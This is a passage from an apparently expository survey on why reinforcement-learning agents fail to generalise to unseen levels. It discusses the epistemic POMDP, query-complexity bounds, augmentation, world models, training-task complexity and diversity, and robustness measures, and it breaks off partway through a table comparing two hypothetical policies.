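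The picture determines the label, so by the usual definition the game is fully observed. For a fully observed Markov decision process, some optimal policy is always deterministic and memoryless. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this result misleads when the agent has only a limited set of training levels. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The training levels, D, leave many environments possible. These all agree on the training levels and differ elsewhere. In the guessing game, each possible environment is a different rule for labelling pictures.
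2. Bayes' rule gives each possible environment M a probability P(M | D).
3. A test episode is equivalent to drawing one environment from this distribution and placing the agent in it without telling it which one it is in.
4. The hidden identity of M affects what the agent's actions will do. The agent therefore faces a partially observable problem, even if each possible environment is fully observed on its own.

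Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. They prove that a policy's return in it equals the return one should expect at test time:

J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D].

Here J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. The equation holds only if the prior probabilities match how environments actually arise. If they do, the policy with the highest expected test return is the optimal policy for the partially observable problem. That policy may need memory, random choices or actions taken only to gain information.

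Another of their examples is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map or look through the windows of the enclosures. Looking through the windows succeeds 95% of the time. In training, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it has no reason to look through the windows. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it has learned the worse strategy for new zoos, although map reading was better in every zoo where it trained. More practice in the same zoos would only strengthen its preference for maps.

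*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), an article for general readers, describes the same failure for a mouse in mazes. If the mouse walks into a wall, it stays where it is and the image does not change, so a deterministic policy sends it into the wall again. A mouse that remembered its last move could try another direction.

This mechanism may have contributed to the failures of 2018, such as the Amidar agent that stood still, but it can't explain all of them. Farebrother and colleagues' agents scored poorly even though they took occasional random actions during the tests, which kept them from repeating a mistake endlessly.

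Nobody can calculate P(M | D) exactly for a game of realistic size, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP, which trains an ensemble of policies on resampled sets of the training levels and uses their disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty. They report that LEEP generalised better than PPO in four Procgen games, though they call it a crude approximation.

Adding memory to an ordinary agent is not enough. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) compares agents with and without a recurrent unit, a part of the network that carries information from one step to the next. With 200 training levels, agents trained for reward did worse with the unit in two Procgen games, Maze and Jumper, which suggests that they overfitted. The unit made no difference in a third game, Miner. Memory may fail to help because an agent makes few mistakes on levels it has mastered, so it gets little practice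 at using memory to recover from them. Memory may also make it easier for the agent to memorise the levels.

### How many queries generalisation can take

Agents face obstacles besides a shortage of training levels. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, let the learner draw as many environments as it likes and count only its queries. In one query, the learner picks any state and action in one of the environments and receives the reward and the next state. This gives the learner more access than real training does, where an agent has to reach a state before it can try anything there.

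In their setting all environments share the same states and actions, an episode lasts H steps, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Two numbers measure how similar the environments are. The first, ξ_r, is the largest difference in reward for the same action in the same state, and the second, ξ_t, is the largest difference in the probabilities of the next state. An older result, the simulation lemma, limits how much the return of a policy π can change between two of these environments:

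|V₁(π) − V₂(π)| ≤ H·ξ_r + H·ξ_t.

Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the environments differ only in their rewards. If the rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's return differs by at most 0.01 between environments, and a policy that is nearly optimal in one is nearly optimal in all of them. If the rewards differ by 0.01 per step, the bound is 1, the whole range of possible returns, so the lemma no longer guarantees anything.

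Malik and colleagues prove that generalising can become extremely expensive once the differences reach this size, about 1/H. They construct a family of environments with identical, deterministic transitions. One policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment, and a known algorithm can solve any single environment efficiently. Even so, a learner that wants at least an even chance of finding a good general policy needs on the order of

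min(|A|^H, 2^d)

queries. Here |A| is the number of actions, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. A good policy is one whose average return is within 1/4 of the best achieved by any linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of its features. With two actions, 30 steps and at least 30 features, the formula gives 2³⁰, or about 1.1 billion queries.

The environments in the proof are trees, in which every sequence of moves leads down a different branch. An optimal branch is easy to find in any one tree, but the small differences in reward make it hard to tell which branch is good in all of them. The learner has to try the branches more or less one by one. More levels would not help, since the learner can already draw them without limit.

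Malik and colleagues also describe extra structure that avoids the problem. The environments must share deterministic transitions, and the shared policy must be nearly optimal from every state, not only from the start. In the maze game, one policy would have to make a nearly optimal move even from squares that a mouse reaches only by mistake.

Under these conditions the learner can choose its actions one step at a time. At each step it samples several environments, tries every action in each, estimates the best return still achievable afterwards and picks the action with the highest average estimate. The stronger condition ensures that the same continuation works in every environment, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the length of the episode. Without that condition, the procedure could lead to a state from which every environment still has a good continuation, but a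 different one in each. When the condition holds, the rewards may differ by any amount between environments, provided that the shared policy exists.

The lower bound is a worst-case result. It proves that some family of similar environments is this hard, not that mazes or Atari games are. The positive result is also narrow, and Malik and colleagues describe its setting as a toy one. They expect the exact condition separating easy from hard families to lie somewhere between the two conditions they studied. Still, the theorem shows that similar levels with a common solution don't guarantee that an agent can generalise efficiently.

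### Changing the method and keeping the levels

Researchers can try to improve generalisation by choosing training levels more carefully or by training against an adversary. They can also keep the same levels and change how the agent learns from them. If test scores then improve, more complex levels cannot be the cause.

Data augmentation alters the images the agent receives, for example by shifting or masking them, but leaves the actions and rewards unchanged. Because the correct action stays the same, the network learns to rely less on whatever was altered. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on six simulated control tasks, training on clean images and testing under visual changes such as new backgrounds, new lighting and shifted cameras. DrQ-v2, which uses mild random shifts, averaged 626.1. SRM, which masks random parts of an image's frequency spectrum,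 averaged 752.0, or 20% more. On four robot manipulation tasks, DrQ-v2 averaged 41.0 and SRM averaged 91.8. The two algorithms may differ in other ways, so augmentation may not account for the whole gain.

Augmentation also requires the designer to decide which features are irrelevant. Langosco and colleagues gave an agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, after training it on levels where the goal could have been either the colour or the shape. Randomly recolouring the training images would have ruled out colour, which helps only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue the shape.

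Regularisation makes it harder for the network to memorise. L2 regularisation, a common form, discourages large weights by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss, where θ are the network's weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which keeps the network from depending on just a few of them. Farebrother and colleagues found that both can help DQN learn more general features. The main benefit they report is that a regularised network learned a changed game considerably faster when they trained it further on that game. This is adaptation, so it is only indirect evidence about zero-shot performance.

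Witty and colleagues tried two simpler ways of limiting memorisation in Amidar. Halving the size of the fully connected layers improved scores across the altered games. Stopping training early also helped slightly, but lowered the score on the normal game. The researchers describe the effects of both methods as minor.

Another method is to use separate networks for the policy and the value function, which often share most of their layers. Suppose a CoinRun agent stands in front of a pit and the coin is off the screen. The right move is to jump, however far away the coin is, but the value depends on that distance because a later reward counts for less. The network can predict the value accurately only if it recognises the level, perhaps by its background. If the layers are shared, the policy can also use the features that identify training levels. Separate networks remove this source of overfitting,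 but a policy trained alone can still memorise its levels, and the agent remains uncertain about new ones.

Exploration during training gives the agent experience of more states. Witty and colleagues trained one agent that took 50 random actions at the start of each episode. Its total reward nearly doubled in all the altered versions of Amidar, and also when it took over from a position that a human player had reached. It outperformed the standard agent in every condition, although both had trained on the same game from the same starting point. This was the largest effect of any change they made to training. It is also evidence against the strict claim that agents need more complex training tasks, at least for small changes to the game like these.

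Exploring during the test can help an agent find out which kind of level it is in, as the epistemic POMDP implies. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* includes an agent trained to spread its visits over as many states as possible instead of collecting reward. In Maze, memory was vital for this agent at every number of training levels, although it had harmed the reward-seeking agent. In Jumper, memory helped with 200 training levels and mattered less with more, and in Miner it helped only with more than 500. Whether memory helps depends on what the agent is trained to do, because an agent trained to cover a whole maze constantly has to leave places it has already visited, while one that has memorised its mazes seldom does.

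### Visual changes and world models

Augmentation trains a network on altered images without specifying what they have in common. A more direct method trains for invariant representations by penalising the network when its internal description of a scene changes but nothing relevant in the scene does. Recent work has applied this method to agents with a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions.

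Learning a world model does not always help an agent generalise. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues also trained their networks to predict the next state and reward. The gap between training and test scores grew on the Thrower task, and a gap appeared on Reacher, where there had been none. They suggest that a model learned from few seeds compounds the bias in the data.

Park and colleagues describe another problem for agents that plan with a world model. An encoder turns the image into a vector, and a second network predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. The agent applies this second network repeatedly to imagine several steps ahead. If an unfamiliar background distorts the first vector, every later prediction starts from a distorted vector, and the errors accumulate.

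Their remedy, VIGOR, alters half the images in each training batch mildly, with small shifts, and the other half strongly, by also overlaying random imagery. One loss acts on the predictions:

‖d(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖².

In this formula, z_t may come from a strongly altered image, but the target z_{t+1} always comes from a mildly altered image of the actual next frame. The network therefore has to make the same prediction however the starting image was altered. A second loss trains the encoder to produce similar vectors for mildly and strongly altered versions of the same frame. Park and colleagues measured how much each loss contributed on two control tasks and two manipulation tasks.

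| Invariance losses in use | Control tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 626.5 | 79.2 |
| Encoder only | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Predictions only | 770.2 | 211.0 |
| Both | 822.5 | 238.3 |

All four versions used the same augmentation, so the differences come from the losses. How the augmentation was applied also mattered. On the control tasks, Park and colleagues' agents averaged 399.4 when every image was strongly altered and 690.2 with mild shifts alone. On the manipulation tasks, strong alterations did better, scoring 148.6 compared with 113.4 for mild ones.

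On the full set of tasks, VIGOR averaged 777.6 for control and 131.8 for manipulation, compared with 599.1 and 40.2 for TD-MPC2, the algorithm it extends. It also outscored every other method in the comparison on both averages, including Dr. G, a 2025 method for world models, which scored 623.7 and 54.0. Adding VIGOR to DreamerV3, another world-model algorithm, raised its averages from 635.3 to 767.8 for control and from 64.3 to 98.1 for manipulation.

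VIGOR's lead over the runner-up, SRM, is less certain than it looks from the averages. On manipulation tasks, VIGOR's mean is 43.6% higher, but its interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, is only 16.2% higher, and the confidence intervals for the interquartile mean overlap. Much of the lead in the mean therefore comes from the highest scores. VIGOR also addresses only changes in appearance. Unseen camera rotations remained difficult, and Park and colleagues leave changes in dynamics, changes of task and tests on real robots to future work.

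In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) changed the place instead of the appearance. They trained world models in one room of a small grid world, froze them, and measured how well they predicted the next step in three other rooms with the same rules of movement. Some models received the agent's direction and global coordinates, others received its direction and its distance from the nearest obstacle on each side, and a third group received all three.

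Prediction errors in the new rooms rose sharply for models that used coordinates, stayed much more stable for models that used distances, and fell in between for the third group. In a more controlled test, Mesbah and Wu kept the room's layout and moved the whole room by 26 or 39 squares. Models that used coordinates still made larger errors, although nothing relevant to movement had changed. The problem persisted in TD-MPC, one of the two algorithms, even though it learned its own internal representation.

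The training room was the same in all these comparisons, so the differences in generalisation came from the information the models received. Mesbah and Wu caution that models given distances were bound to do well here, because distances to nearby walls stay the same when a room moves. The study is preliminary, and it measures errors in predicting a single step, so it gives no direct evidence of how much reward an agent would collect in the new rooms.

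### Differences the agent must not ignore

Invariance helps when a difference between levels doesn't affect which action is right. Changes in dynamics often do affect this, since a robot carrying a heavy load may have to push harder with its legs than an unloaded one in the same position. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) examines when a single policy that cannot observe the context is good enough.

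A policy that cannot tell levels apart has to act the same way whenever it is in the same state. Suppose the reward lies ten steps east in half the levels and ten steps west in the others. Such a policy has to set off in the same direction every time, so at best it reaches the reward after ten steps in half the levels and after at least 30 in the rest. A policy that knows the context needs ten steps in all of them. If the rewarded areas overlap, the difference nearly disappears, because walking to the overlap works in every level.

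Beukman and colleagues prove that the loss from ignoring the context can be arbitrarily large when different contexts require conflicting actions, but can be small when the goals are close enough together. This helps explain why training one policy on many varied levels often works well but fails when the levels conflict in this way.

Researchers usually make a policy aware of its context by adding the context to its observations. Beukman and colleagues instead use the context to generate the weights of a small additional network, which they insert between the layers of the main one. If the context is the load a robot carries, for example, a heavier load can change how the robot responds to the position of its joints, while most of the network stays the same for all loads. They report that this method generalises better than the usual approach in several environments and is less harmed by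 irrelevant context variables.

The method needs the context as an input, which may not be available on a new level. A robot without a load sensor would have to infer the load from the results of its first steps. That requires memory and perhaps some deliberate testing, as in the epistemic POMDP, where the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

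## Task complexity as a prerequisite

Most of the remedies described so far change how an agent learns, not the levels it trains on. Another view is that these levels are often too simple, and that agents would generalise better if they trained on more complex tasks. To test this, researchers need a measure of complexity that does not depend on how well a particular agent performs.

### Counting policies

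Meulemans and colleagues name four properties that make a problem more complex: the number of states, the number of goals, the number of actions, and the number and behaviour of other agents. An experimenter could add states by enlarging the world, add goals by letting each goal combine more conditions, add actions by letting the agent throw things, or add more agents.

To show how fast a problem can grow, they count the deterministic policies open to an agent that stores one action for every combination of state and goal. With |A| actions, |S| states and |G| goals, the number is

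|A|^(|S| × |G|).

Adding states or goals enlarges the space of possible policies much faster than adding actions does. With 4 actions, 10 states and 3 goals, a policy must assign an action to each of the 10 × 3 = 30 state-goal combinations, so there are 4³⁰ possible policies, or about 10¹⁸. Doubling the goals to 6 raises this to 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, while doubling the actions to 8 raises it only to 8³⁰, or about 10²⁷.

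Meulemans and colleagues think that this growth probably greatly overstates how much harder learning becomes. A neural network uses the same weights across combinations, so if a mouse learns to walk towards visible cheese, those weights also determine its move in every state that looks similar. Feedback helps too, because discovering the right action for one of the 30 combinations rules out three-quarters of the remaining policies. Filling the table therefore takes about 30 discoveries, not 10¹⁸ trials. This works only if the agent can judge each action separately, which it cannot do in the tree-shaped environments that Malik and colleagues constructed. Memory also makes the problem larger, because a policy that depends on everything the agent has seen so far must cover many more combinations.

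The formula measures complexity without accounting for the length of a task. If two mazes have the same number of squares, but the cheese is three moves away in one and fifty in the other, a mouse moving at random will find it far less often in the second. The formula also mixes complexity with diversity. Raising the number of possible goals in a family of levels from three to six makes the task harder for a policy, but it also makes the levels differ more from one another. An experimenter could raise complexity alone by lengthening the route in every maze and keeping the number of mazes the same.

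Because the count is a poor guide to how much computing power generalisation requires, Meulemans and colleagues propose measuring this directly. They would train agents with one algorithm while varying the complexity of the environment, the size of the network, the computing power and the amount of training data. For each degree of complexity, they would record how much computing power the agents need to pass a fixed threshold on almost all test tasks. The result would be a scaling law, a formula that predicts the computing power needed for generalisation from the complexity of the problem. They suggest starting with separate laws for states, goals and actions, perhaps in simple two-dimensional worlds, and then looking for a formula that combines them. They do not know whether such clean laws exist, or whether results from small worlds would hold in larger ones. The only earlier work they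 found in this direction related the performance of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, to board size in the game Hex.

### Complexity and difficulty

A task with a given number of states, goals and actions can be hard for one agent and easy for another. Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, separated two sources of difficulty in the Procgen games. To measure the difficulty of perception, they simplified the images, either by marking objects off from the background or by giving each type of object its own label, and recorded how much the agents' scores on unseen levels changed. To measure the difficulty of learning from reward, they gave the agents labelled images throughout and withheld some rewards at random. In one condition, a reward of 10 arrived only one time in four but was worth 40, so the best policy stayed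 the same while the feedback became rarer.

Compared with the other games, Maze had images that were hard for the agents to interpret and rewards that were hard to learn from. Plunder, in which the agent must shoot every object that looks like a given cue, has simple rules, but its images were also hard to interpret. Leaper, by contrast, had images that were easy to interpret but rewards that were hard to learn from.

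Govindarajan and colleagues then pretrained a visual network, without rewards, to predict the next frame of a game. Agents that used this network improved only on the benchmark games already classed as visually hard. The states, goals and actions of those games had not changed, so the tasks were as complex as before but less difficult for these agents. A low score alone therefore does not show that a task is complex.

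### The argument from shortcuts

Parts of the case for complex training appear in several works, and the full argument below is a reconstruction:

1. Training reinforces any rule that earns reward on the training levels, whether or not it is the rule the designer had in mind.
2. In simple or narrow tasks, a shortcut or a memorised route earns as much as a general rule and is easier to learn.
3. In complex and varied tasks, shortcuts fail more often and there is more to memorise, so at some point a general rule becomes the easier solution.
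4. An agent must therefore train on complex tasks in order to learn a general rule.

The first premise has good support. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had learned a rule that earned full reward in training. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) reports another case from a three-dimensional survival game, where agents learned to open doors by jumping while holding the latch instead of lifting it by hand, as intended.

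*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for the second and third premises. Hill and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it written instructions such as "find a box" or "find a not box". The second instruction meant going to whichever object was not the box. The agent learned to find every object by name, but it practised the negated instruction with only some of the words. They then tested it on negation with the remaining words.

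| Words practised with "not" | Success in training | Success with other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

An agent choosing at random between the two objects would succeed half the time. After practising with six words, the trained agent did worse, because it usually went to the object it was supposed to avoid. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had in effect learned a list, in which "not a box" stood for the other objects it had practised with. Such a list contains 6 × 5 = 30 pairs of an instruction and an acceptable object for six words, and 9,900 for 100 words, whereas the rule "avoid the named object" stays the same length. Success in training fell as the number of words grew, which is consistent with memorising becoming harder. This account fits the shortcut argument well, but Hill and colleagues say they cannot explain why systematic generalisation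 emerges.

The experiment supports only part of the third premise. The number of words changed, but the task was always to choose one of two objects in a room. The training therefore became more varied, while each task remained about equally complex. The argument's conclusion mentions only complexity, so it does not follow if variety is what makes the shortcut fail.

Both premises also have exceptions. Simple training does not always produce a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found no overfitting when their pole-balancing agents observed four numbers instead of an image. A shortcut can also persist in a large and demanding training set, as "go right" did in the CoinRun levels of Langosco and colleagues. Moving the coin in a few of those levels brought a large improvement without making the rest of the game more complex.

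### What a richer environment adds

Hill and colleagues also examined whether an agent generalises better in a more realistic environment. They mainly tested whether it could apply a familiar verb to an object it had never used with that verb. In the three-dimensional room, an agent that had learned to find all the objects but lift only some of them could lift the others almost perfectly. In a harder version, an agent that had lifted every object but put only some of them on a bed or a tray successfully placed the others there more than 90% of the time.

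They then built a similar putting task on a flat grid. Both environments had ten objects, and the agent practised putting three of them on a bed before the researchers tested it on the other seven. Agents in the three-dimensional room succeeded in 63% of the tests, compared with 40% on the grid, although both groups scored almost perfectly in training.

The three-dimensional task is more complex by most measures. The agent has 26 actions instead of 4, and finding an object takes about 20 decisions instead of 6. But most of the difference in generalisation between the environments came from how the agent observed its world. On the original grid, the agent saw the whole room from above. Hill and colleagues kept the room and actions the same but gave the agent a smaller view that moved with it, so that it always appeared in the same place in the image. Success with new objects rose from 40%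 to 60%. Limiting the view without centring it on the agent did not have this effect.

Movement also helped agents generalise. Hill and colleagues trained one network to move towards an object described by its colour and shape, and a nearly identical network to point out the object in a still image. On new combinations of colour and shape, the moving agent succeeded every time and the still-image network 80% of the time. The moving agent saw each object from many angles and distances, which they compare to data augmentation. To check whether the regular language of the instructions explained the good results, they also trained agents on a grid task with or without instructions. Both groups generalised well above chance, so language was probably not the main cause.

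These results support a weaker claim than the shortcut argument requires. Some features of a rich environment help an agent generalise, but an experimenter can add the most useful ones to a simple grid. All the environments were simulated, and lifting an object in the three-dimensional room was easier than in reality because the object's shape made little difference.

### AdA and XLand 2.0

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) varied the training tasks on a much larger scale. They trained DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) in XLand 2.0, a three-dimensional environment with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a world (a layout of terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and rules for how objects react). For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Some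 tasks hide the rules, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. Some versions of the training also include a second player.

AdA sees the world through first-person images and makes one or more attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets between attempts, but the agent remembers the earlier ones. Its network weights do not change during a test. Its score with only one attempt measures zero-shot generalisation, and any improvement with further attempts measures adaptation.

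AdA's score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the training distribution. Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 tasks by hand and tested both AdA and human players on them. Both improved over a similar number of attempts. However, humans could use one object as a tool to push two others together, and AdA could not. With all the rules visible, AdA solved a task that required careful handling of eight objects on a high plateau, while the human players failed it.

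Bauer and colleagues compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with training on a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Networks of the same size scored higher after training on the larger pool, especially on the tasks where they did worst. The gain was greater for the larger of the two networks, which suggests that large networks overfit more easily to a small pool. The comparison is mainly evidence about diversity, since the larger pool contained more tasks of the same general kind.

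In a separate experiment, Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of complexity. One group of agents trained on 4,000 layouts combined with 50,000 games. The other group had the same goals, objects and rules but always played in an empty room, with no obstacles to get around. To keep the number of tasks similar, the researchers gave the empty room 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. In the empty room, scores began to fall when the Transformer, the part of the network that serves as its memory, grew beyond 42 million parameters (adjustable weights). With many layouts, scores kept rising up to at least 75 million. Bauer and colleagues conclude that low complexity can limit the benefit of larger networks.

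That conclusion is uncertain because the two groups differed in more than complexity. Both began by imitating a previously trained agent, but the empty-room group's teacher came from a line of more than six generations of agents, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the teacher's influence from that of the tasks. They also describe the empty-room tasks as less diverse as well as less complex. They tested each group on its own kind of task, so the results are evidence about how well networks of different sizes do within each family of tasks, but not about whether training on many layouts would have made an agent better in the empty room or anywhere else.

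In other experiments, AdA's scores rose as its Transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, given equal numbers of training steps. They rose most when the agent had many attempts. But larger networks require more computation per step, and when Bauer and colleagues held total computation constant, the best size was about 57 million parameters. Complex tasks were also not enough on their own to make a large network useful, because the largest network needed help to start learning. When it learned entirely from its own experience, it did much worse than a network with 23 million parameters, but it did better than the smaller network when both first imitated a small trained agent for 4 billion frames.

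### Tasks too complex to learn from

An agent learns nothing from a task in which it never earns a reward. AdA's designers faced this problem because most tasks drawn at random from their pool were probably either too hard or too easy to be useful. They compared three ways of choosing tasks:

- Uniform sampling gives every task in the pool the same chance.
- No-op filtering first compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. It admits a task if the agent's results are different enough from that policy's and the agent has not already mastered the task.
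- Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of tasks on which the agent still seems to have the most to gain, and trains the agent on those.

Both selective methods did much better than uniform sampling, both in zero-shot tests and with more attempts. Prioritised level replay was the best of the three, particularly when the agent had many attempts. Both selective methods chose simple tasks at first and more complex ones as the agent improved, although neither measures complexity. Access to complex tasks was therefore not enough, since the agents that sampled uniformly also had access to them.

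Avalon is an even clearer case. Albrecht and colleagues designed 20 tasks for it, all with the same physics, actions and reward. The agent gains energy by eating and loses it through falls and attacks, so every task amounts to reaching food. In the easiest task, the food is next to the agent. Fifteen other basic tasks each involve at most one obstacle, such as a cliff to climb or a gap to bridge, and four compound tasks combine several of these skills.

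Agents trained on worlds of random difficulty learned almost nothing. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the average human scores 1, they scored 0.001 on the easiest task and 0 on all the others. Albrecht and colleagues then started the agents on easy worlds, raising the maximum difficulty of a task slightly after each success and lowering it after each failure. With the same algorithm and number of steps, the agents scored 0.72 on the easiest task, 0.23 on climbing and 0.08 on bridging. Their average on the four compound tasks was only 0.03, and ten times as much training raised it to 0.04.

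Albrecht and colleagues report that the agents in these tests, which had trained only on the 16 basic tasks, did at least as well as agents trained on all 20, even on the compound tasks. This is evidence against the claim that agents need to train on tasks as complex as those they will later face, but it is weak because neither group came anywhere near solving the compound tasks. Variety also helped agents learn individual tasks. Agents that trained only on climbing or only on avoiding predators failed to learn the task, but agents that also trained on other tasks partly mastered both.

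### Separating complexity from diversity

An agent can master a very complex task and still be unable to do anything else. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of Go, a narrow task in which reinforcement learning has matched or exceeded human performance. Complexity without diversity is therefore not sufficient for generalisation. Complexity could still be necessary, but this is hard to test because experiments that make training more complex often make it more diverse too. AdA's 4,000 layouts, for example, were both more complex and more diverse than the empty room.

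A fairer experiment would have four groups of agents. Two would train on simple levels and two on complex ones. Within each pair, one group would have few distinct levels and the other many. All four would get the same amount of training and take the same test on unseen levels. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 with this design. Two recent studies come close. One varies diversity while keeping complexity fixed, and the other varies each in a separate set of experiments.

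*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced a grid world called Banyan, in which the agent has to make a goal object by combining or transforming other objects in the right order. The room layout, object identities and recipe structure can vary independently. In every training set, the recipes ranged from one to six stages deep, so diversity could increase without making the longest tasks longer.

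Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks and then moved them to a second set with new layouts, objects or recipe structures. The more diverse the first set was, the less the agents' success initially dropped on the second. A small drop can be as misleading as a small generalisation gap, but agents with more diverse training also performed better at the start of the second set. Diversity alone can therefore improve zero-shot performance. The study does not show that complexity is unnecessary, because every group trained on the six-stage recipes. The researchers also included shorter recipes as a built-in curriculum, because longer ones are hard to learn from scratch.

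Agents that trained on ten sets of tasks in succession did worse on the tenth when the sets were more diverse. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures in each set, success at the end of a set rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, agents reached only 81% on the tenth, but their success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without further training on it. Seth and colleagues infer that these agents kept improving at what the sets had in common and became worse at learning what was specific to each new one. Larger networks and several continual-learning methods did not solve the problem, and the same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics-based environment.

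Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) varied complexity more directly in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to play text adventures in which the number of rooms, number of objects and quest length can be set separately. Each group of agents trained for the same number of episodes, either on one kind of game or on an equal mixture of two. All the games below have a shortest solution of four steps, and the percentages are success rates.

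| Training | Test: 8 rooms, 3 objects | Test: 2 rooms, 12 objects | Test: 8 rooms, 12 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 8% | 3% |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 68% | 50% | 51% |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 27% | 54% | 27% |
| Mixture of the previous two | 52% | 41% | 34% |

In the hardest of these games, with 8 rooms and 12 objects, agents trained with more rooms did much better than agents trained on the simplest game. They reached 51%, the same as agents trained on the hardest game itself. But agents trained with 12 objects in two rooms did no better in the hardest game than agents trained on the simplest one, and did considerably worse when there were many rooms and few objects. The effect of complexity therefore depended on which part of the task became more complex.

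Training on the simplest game alone raised success in the hardest from 3% to 27%, which contradicts the strict claim that agents cannot generalise without complex training. But these agents started as language models pretrained on large amounts of text, so an agent starting from random weights might not do the same. Simple training was much less useful for longer quests. In games with four rooms, six objects and eight-step solutions, none of the groups in the table succeeded more than 21% of the time, while agents trained on such games reached 59%.

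To test diversity, Wang and Ammanabrolu used a different text environment, in which the agent does household chores. They varied the number of types of chore in training while keeping the amount of training data constant. Agents trained only to pick up an object and place it somewhere succeeded in 59% of unseen tasks of all types. Agents trained on four other types succeeded in 80%, and agents trained on all six in 74%. Even at picking and placing, the agents trained on the four other types did better than those trained only on that chore, by 82% to 63%. Diversity helped, but the size of its effect cannot be compared with that of extra rooms, because the two results come from different environments.

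## Robustness as a prerequisite

An agent that has trained on many complex tasks may still fail every level of a certain kind, or fall over when pushed slightly. The other half of the reconstructed thesis is that an agent must overcome such weaknesses before it can generalise. To assess this claim, we need to know what "robust" means, because researchers use the word for several different properties.

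### What researchers mean by robustness

A walking robot tolerates disturbances if it stays upright when its sensors are slightly wrong, its motors deliver less force than its policy specified, or a gust of wind hits it. Researchers can measure this tolerance in the training environment by adding a disturbance and recording how far the return falls. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test on a simulated two-legged walker. Policies trained without noise averaged a return of about 3,724 when undisturbed and only 938 when the observations were very noisy.

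Robustness can also mean performing well on the worst levels. A mouse that always fails in one kind of maze is not robust in this sense, even if nothing disturbs it.

A third use of the word describes the training algorithm instead of the finished policy. An algorithm is reliable if it produces similarly good policies every time it runs with a new random seed. The seed here determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training, whereas in Procgen it selects a level. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that results on four MuJoCo tasks can be quite sensitive to these seeds and to other implementation details. An unreliable algorithm may still occasionally produce a policy that tolerates disturbances well, so reliability matters here mainly because it affects the evidence. If a comparison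 uses three runs per method, luck may explain the result.

### Averages, worst cases and CVaR

Training normally maximises average return. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the robust objective as

max over π of [ min over U in 𝒰 of J(π, U) ].

Here J(π, U) is the expected return of policy π, and U is whatever the designer is unsure about: the observations, the actions, the dynamics or the reward. The uncertainty set 𝒰 contains every possibility the policy should withstand. The best policy under this objective has the highest worst-case expected return.

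When the dynamics are uncertain, an algorithm can apply the same idea one step at a time. The value of taking action a in state s becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over P of E[V(s′)],

where r is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and P ranges over the transition probabilities in the uncertainty set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with four possible next states, whose estimated probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a certain distance of this estimate, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). With a radius of 0.1, the set includes the distribution that raises the first two probabilities by 0.05 and lowers the other two by the same amount. It excludes the one that divides all the probability equally between the first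 two states.

Suppose the least likely of the four states is a fall, worth 0, and each of the others is worth 10. The chance of a fall is 10%, so the ordinary expected value is 9. The worst distribution in the set raises that chance to about 26%, which lowers the expected value to about 7.4. A robust algorithm uses 7.4 when it compares this action with others.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst share α of the levels:

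CVaR_α(π) = E[J_c(π) | J_c(π) ≤ q_α],

where J_c(π) is the policy's expected return on level c, and q_α is the return that separates the worst share α from the rest. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks, it approaches the return on the worst level.

Two hypothetical policies play the same 100 levels. Policy A always solves 90 of them and never solves the other 10. Policy B solves each level 85% of the time.

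| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
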